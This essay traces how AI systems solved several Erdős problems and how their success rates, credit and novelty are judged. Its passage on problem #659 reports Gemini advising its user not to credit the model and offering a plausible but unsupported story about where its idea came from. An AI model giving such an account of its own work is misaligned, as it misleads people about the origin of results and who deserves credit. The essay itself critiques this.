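Whether #281 counts as a new result depends on whether one means the proof or the answer. Tao's wiki lists it in Section 2 because the answer followed from older theorems. Feng and colleagues list it among the novel autonomous results, although they define that category as first correct solutions, and this was not the first.

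### Problem #728: a new answer by a familiar method

Problem #728 is nearly the reverse of #281, because its answer seems to have been new but the method was close to an existing one. It concerns factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. For example, 7! 5! divides 10! 2!, and the gap is 2.

The question was too loose as the site first stated it. If a = n, the two products are equal and the gap is b, which can be arbitrarily large. Requiring a and b to stay below n by a fixed proportion would exclude such cases.

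*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had written from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the question, and people on the forum agreed it was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could also handle the version they had identified as the intended one. The response was yes, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January.

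That proof shows that the gap can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where k is the gap. The task is then to find an m for which the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k divides the central binomial coefficient C(m).

The proof uses Kummer's theorem: the number of times a prime p divides C(m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For instance, 3 is 11 in base 2, and adding 11 to 11 takes two carries, so C(3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof requires an m that produces many carries for every small prime, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. A counting argument shows that such an m exists between M and 2M for every large M. For primes above 2k, the necessary carries occur automatically. If m = 48, for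 example, the next number is 7², but 48 is 66 in base 7, so doubling it produces the two carries needed.

Some forum users at first thought that the second attempt had used a human's mathematical observation, but Barreto said it had not. Tao also vouched for the result's autonomy, though with qualifications. He said that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after feedback on a first attempt and in a form that the site's community had reconstructed. Grayzel considers Tao's parenthetical qualifications important.

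People therefore contributed more to #728 than to #281. They decided which theorem would count as an answer to #728 and told the operator that the first one did not count, but they supplied no steps of the proof.

KoishiChan searched for an earlier solution and found none, but the mathematician Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem and the near-random behaviour of digits in a paper on closely related questions. When people on the forum asked him about the new proof, he replied on 11 January that he could modify his argument to get a similar result, which he then wrote up. Barreto, also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses in their paper that the AI argument closely follows earlier human ones.

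### Problem #659: a long conversation

Problem #659 is to find sets of n points in the plane that determine at most a constant times n/√(log n) different distances, with any four points determining at least three. In *Solution to a Problem of Erdős Concerning Distances and Points*, Grayzel (2026) credits Gemini 3.0 with the core idea but also thanks several people for their help.

One of them was Desmond Weisenberg, who had pointed out on the site that the condition on four points amounts to avoiding six shapes. Grayzel pasted that comment into his first prompt, along with a screenshot of the problem. Unlike Somani's prompt, Grayzel's included useful human mathematics that was not part of the question.

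Grayzel had misread the notation and thought a single example would be enough, so he asked for a program to guess and check solutions. Gemini's first reply nevertheless proposed the construction he eventually used, a rectangular grid with steps of 1 in one direction and √2 in the other.

The reasoning in that reply was weaker than its idea. The reply ruled out squares because the two steps differ, but a grid with steps 1 and 2 contains squares of side 2. It also ruled out equilateral triangles in any rectangular grid, but with steps 1 and √3, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, √3) form one. Neither shape occurs in a grid with steps 1 and √2, but that needs a proof.

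Grayzel then turned down the model's offer of more simulations and asked for a proof. He noticed that the draft had skipped one of the six shapes, a rhombus. He passed versions back and forth between Gemini and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 corrected a citation that Gemini had got wrong. He went through the result line by line over several hours, then took it to Peter Winkler, a professor at Dartmouth. Winkler thought the proof was correct but strangely written, and his main criticism was that it did not show that a key theorem applied. Grayzel felt that he could not call the final version either human-written or AI-generated.

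A 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer already contained most of the solution, from joint work with Ben Lund. According to Feng and colleagues, the post did not cover one of the six shapes, a trapezoid made of four corners of a regular pentagon. Grayzel credits Gemini in the acknowledgements with the observation that the same grid excludes this shape. Every squared distance in the grid is a whole number of the form x² + 2y², so the ratio of any two is rational. In a regular pentagon, the ratio of the squared diagonal to the squared side is (3 + √5)/2, which is irrational.

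Gemini's output also included advice to Grayzel not to credit the model, on the grounds that it had taken the grid from its training data, where the grid was "mathematical folklore". This is poor evidence of where the idea came from, because a language model has no record of which documents shaped an answer and can generate a plausible story about its sources as easily as a false citation.

### Autonomy and difficulty

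A few days before Somani's run, Tao said that the more of the work AI had done on an Erdős problem, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. When AI worked alone, the proofs were short and mostly followed a standard technique. AI also helped to modify existing solutions, for example by completing a partial one. People reached moderately complicated new solutions through longer exchanges with AI, which supplied key steps or calculations. For the hardest problems, people wrote research papers by mostly traditional means and used AI for secondary tasks such as code, references and pictures.

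Several cases fit this well. AI solutions to #729 and #401 followed within days of #728, and people then noticed that modified versions of the #728 argument solve both. Aletheia solved #1051 alone. Feng and colleagues call that result only slightly non-trivial, and generalising it into a research paper took a collaboration between mathematicians and AI systems. Problem #281 fits on difficulty, given Tao's assessment, but less well on novelty, because its technique was standard only in another field.

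People tend to step in when a model gets stuck, and models get stuck more often on hard problems, so the problems models solve alone will usually be the easier ones. The trade-off therefore does not mean that human help makes a result deeper. As models improve, they should solve harder problems alone. The solution to #1196 later in 2026 suggests that this happened. One prompt produced a new approach to a 60-year-old problem that specialists had worked on, though experts had to untangle the proof.

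### Who should get the credit

The case against giving Somani much credit is that he apparently added no mathematics. If he pasted in a public question and the model returned a complete proof, anyone with the same subscription could have done the same.

The case for crediting Somani is that nobody else had done what he did. Grayzel argues that working out when AI can help may matter more than working out how. He thinks following the field closely put him in a position to get lucky. He also admits that he found #659 by clicking the site's button for a random open problem about three times, and he cannot say how much his criteria for a good problem contributed.

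Choosing problems well is probably a skill, but #281 is weak evidence that Somani has it, because we don't know how many other problems he tried. A fair test would compare his success rate with the same model's success rate on randomly chosen problems.

Credit for an idea is also separate from responsibility for a paper. Feng and colleagues argue that people should always be the authors of mathematics papers, even when AI produced all the mathematics, because an author has to answer for errors and missing attributions. Grayzel followed this approach by crediting Gemini with the idea and taking responsibility for any mistakes himself. Sothanaphan's wording varies, describing Barreto in the abstract as the operator of the AI system that solved #728, but in the acknowledgements as the person who "produced the original proofs".

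It can also be hard to establish who solved a problem first. Aletheia found the solution to #397 in December 2025, weeks before Somani's run, but Feng's team held it back while they checked the literature. They say they could prove the date from their internal logs, but they were willing to give up the claim to priority. Grayzel advises others to work fast because he expected the easy problems to run out within months. That makes sense for someone who wants to be first, but it leaves less time to search the literature for a solution that may be decades old.

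## How often such attempts succeeded

A single success is compatible with almost any success rate, because people post proofs but rarely announce failed attempts. If 50 people each gave a model one open problem, and the model solved 2% of such problems, the chance that at least one of them would get a proof is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Tao (2026) described this bias in a Mastodon post on 17 January, about six and a half hours before Somani announced the proof of #281 on X. He wrote that a person or company whose tool makes no progress on an open problem has little incentive to report it, and that negative results are less likely to go viral even when reported. Three projects from that winter ran models on many Erdős problems, but only one published a full count.

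### The Ivanisvili–Seven database

Tao's post recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database in which the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set out to record every attempt, including the failures. It takes questions from the Erdős problems site and MathOverflow, and anyone can contribute an attempt made by one of the most advanced models. Most of the attempts are by GPT-5.2 Pro, the model Somani used, so the database is the closest thing to a general record of that model's results.

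Reviewers can label an answer as incorrect, partial or accepted, among other labels. "Technicality" means the answer settles the question as worded but not the intended problem, and "known" means it reproduces a known result. On the site, "solved" means only that the model claimed to have a solution, so the number of "solved" entries doesn't show how many answers were correct.

Tao put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With a little over 600 problems still open, that would mean 6 to 12 solutions, which he considered impressive. But he added that the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems and did not yet suggest that the median problem was within reach.

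His figure is rough, and he did not say how many attempts he counted or which labels he treated as successes. Contributors also decide what to submit, so some reporting bias may remain.

Problem #281 shows how much the labels matter. After Tao checked GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, the natural label would have been "accepted". After KoishiChan's comment, a reviewer could also have chosen "trivial", which covers answers that follow immediately from standard results. "Known" fits less well, because the model didn't reproduce the older proof.

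Somani's two successes, #397 and #281, came a week apart. If the model solved 2% of problems and he had picked just two at random, the chance of solving both would have been 1 in 2,500. He probably tried other problems as well, or chose ones that suited the model, or both.

### GPT-Erdos

Somani later organised a larger experiment, GPT-Erdos, in which a team of undergraduates ran GPT-5.2 Pro and Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long web searches, on unsolved Erdős problems. *Autoformalization and the Future of Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a press release from Somani's company, Eclipse, reports some accepted solutions, partial progress and rediscoveries. It gives no figures for these outcomes or for the number of problems tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

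According to the release, failures are often "failures of specification" rather than errors, meaning that the model meets the technical criteria but doesn't produce what people wanted. This does happen, but in Google DeepMind's study, which did publish its counts, plain errors were much more common.

Somani also suggested measuring a proof's novelty by the minimum complexity needed to express it. A proof would score low if it only put new parameters into existing theorems, and high if it needed several new, non-trivial theorems. #281 scores low, since Rogers' theorem and the Davenport–Erdős theorem settle it in a few lines. But someone who applied the test on 17 January without knowing Rogers' theorem would have scored it higher, because the measure depends on a complete list of existing results, which nobody has.

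### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

Feng and colleagues avoided selective reporting by running Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. An AI check then narrowed the answers to 212 candidates, and human experts graded 200 of these.

The experts found that 137 of the 200 answers were wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the problem in a meaningful way. The other 50 correctly answered an unintended version of it. The loophole in the first wording of #728 shows how this can happen.

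Among the 187 graded answers that failed, errors outnumbered misreadings by almost three to one. These answers had already passed an AI check, but more than two-thirds of them were wrong. A model's approval is not enough to establish a proof, and these results are much better evidence of that than any single anecdote.

Of the 13 meaningful answers, nine were already in the literature and only four seemed to be new. For some of the nine, Aletheia had found the existing solution, and for others it had rediscovered the result. In a February 2026 revision, the team reclassified its answer to #935 as a rediscovery, but the abstract still lists five new solutions and eight old ones. Quanta Magazine counts four new and nine old.

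Even the count of four may be too high, because the team's warning about "subconscious plagiarism" applies to every answer in the study, and experts can only rule out the sources they find. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

Problem #281 was one of the 687 problems Aletheia failed to solve, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved it about six weeks later. One failed attempt by one system is only weak evidence that a problem is beyond AI in general.

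### Three definitions of success

The same run gives very different success rates depending on what one counts.

| What counts as success | Answers | Share of the 700 problems | Share of the 200 graded answers | Does #281 count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct proof of some reading of the problem | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% | Yes |
| A correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% | Yes |
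| A correct answer that was not already in the literature | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% | No, because two older theorems imply it |

One could honestly report this study's success rate as 31.5% or 0.6%, which differ by a factor of 55. The choice of denominator matters almost as much as the definition of success. Dividing by 200 is reasonable for estimating how often an answer is worth an expert's time to read, but 700 is the right denominator for deciding whether to give a model an open problem.

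Tao's "percentage point or two" is close to the figure in the middle row. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the database used different models and had no fixed list of problems, but it is some reason to think neither figure is far off.

The third row shows whether the answer was new. If one counts new proofs instead, #281 qualifies. Feng and colleagues' four problems would then need a separate assessment, and so would their nine old ones, because a rediscovered result can have a new proof.

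Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped about 100 Erdős problems be listed as solved since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original, valid proof of a previously unsolved problem with little human input.

### From #1196 to the unit distance problem

These rates were soon out of date. In April 2026 Liam Price, who had no advanced training in mathematics, got a solution to Erdős problem #1196 from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. According to Physics World, he gave the model no mathematical information beyond the problem statement.

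Problem #1196 is about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers above 1 in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each such set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) over its members n, where log is the natural logarithm. The score of {2, 5, 9, 21} is about 0.91. He showed that the scores have an upper limit, and he conjectured that the highest possible score falls toward 1 as the smallest allowed number grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford who had proved a related conjecture of Erdős's in his doctoral thesis, had tried to prove this one and got stuck.

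Earlier attempts had begun by translating the problem into probability theory, according to Nature. GPT-5.2 Pro kept the original formulation, but its solution still implied a link between numbers and probability. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had not been impressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

But #1196 doesn't give a success rate either. Price told Scientific American that he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes", and he did not say how many attempts had failed. He and Kevin Barreto had been giving models batches of problems since December. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were. If the wording has that much effect, a rate measured with one prompt may be too low for another.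 Somani's prompt apparently contained no such encouragement.

Until May, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised Bloom because several companies were also working on the problems. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is #90 on the site. In 1946, Erdős posed the problem of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model used algebraic number theory to build arrangements with more such pairs than he had thought possible.

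This result was much more significant than the solution to #281. Tim Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. A group that included Bloom then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

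OpenAI had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to the company's statement in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, a phrase that doesn't specify how many problems it tried. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, including solutions to further Erdős problems. The company said each cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI did write that the company had tried other major problems and failed, in a post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

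That May, a second Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős statements written in Lean (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars per problem. Lean guarantees that the proofs are correct, but the count depends on what counts as one problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same question, and that only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved.

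### FrontierMath Erdős and the October proofs

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid most of these difficulties. Every model gets the same 68 formal statements, one attempt at each, and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Nobody helps the model during the run, and it has no internet access, but it can consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. The organisers report the result for every problem, including failures.

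In the first published round, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by solving two problems, #74 and #126. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Each solution cost more than $200 and took about 15 hours of working time, compared with the 41 minutes GPT-5.2 Pro had spent on #281.

The 3% score and the similar 1 to 2% from January come from very different sets of problems. The January figures cover nearly everything on the open list, including questions that hardly anybody had tried. Bloom picked the 68 so that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. Problem #281 probably doesn't belong in that group, since Tao thought that a competent specialist could have solved it.

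After the organisers gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, its total rose to five problems. One of the three additions was #1, a 1931 problem that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n positive integers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model disproved this by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

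In repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved #74 all six times and #126 all four times. It solved #1 in two of four attempts, and #548 and #571 in one of three each. It made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them. The chance of success therefore varies widely by problem. It averages 3%, but the model solves a few problems almost every time and practically never solves many others.

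Making more attempts was also expensive. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five solutions.

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs at once, which settled many of the benchmark's problems. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems (a quarter) had solutions, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page. The page includes solutions from any source, with or without AI, and most sources had no $300 limit, so this fraction is not any model's score. The 700 proofs are only the successes, so they do not give a success rate by themselves.

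### Reading #281 after October

The success on #281 is harder to dismiss as luck now than it was in January, when a sceptic could reasonably have done so because the tool failed about 98 times in 100. Later models have since solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades, and the proof of the unit distance result, like those of #281 and #1196, used a method from another part of mathematics. People chose to publicise all three cases, so they do not show how often a model succeeds when it tries this, but they make it unlikely that the idea behind #281 was a one-off.

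The January rates remain good evidence about GPT-5.2 Pro and other models of that time. Tao was judging those tools when he said the median problem was not yet within reach. His judgement fits the results from Aletheia and the database, but it is a poor guide to what models could do by the autumn.

If anything, the later results lower the standing #281 had in January, because "AI solved an open Erdős problem" came to cover both #281, a neglected question that followed from two known theorems, and a conjecture that a field had worked on since 1946. GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts also suggest that 1 or 2% is the wrong estimate of GPT-5.2 Pro's chance of solving #281 in particular.

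Tests of newer models cannot help estimate how often GPT-5.2 Pro would solve the problem, because the proof has been public since January 2026 and may be in their training data. A clean test would be to give the original GPT-5.2 Pro only the problem statement many more times, with web search off, and publish every answer.
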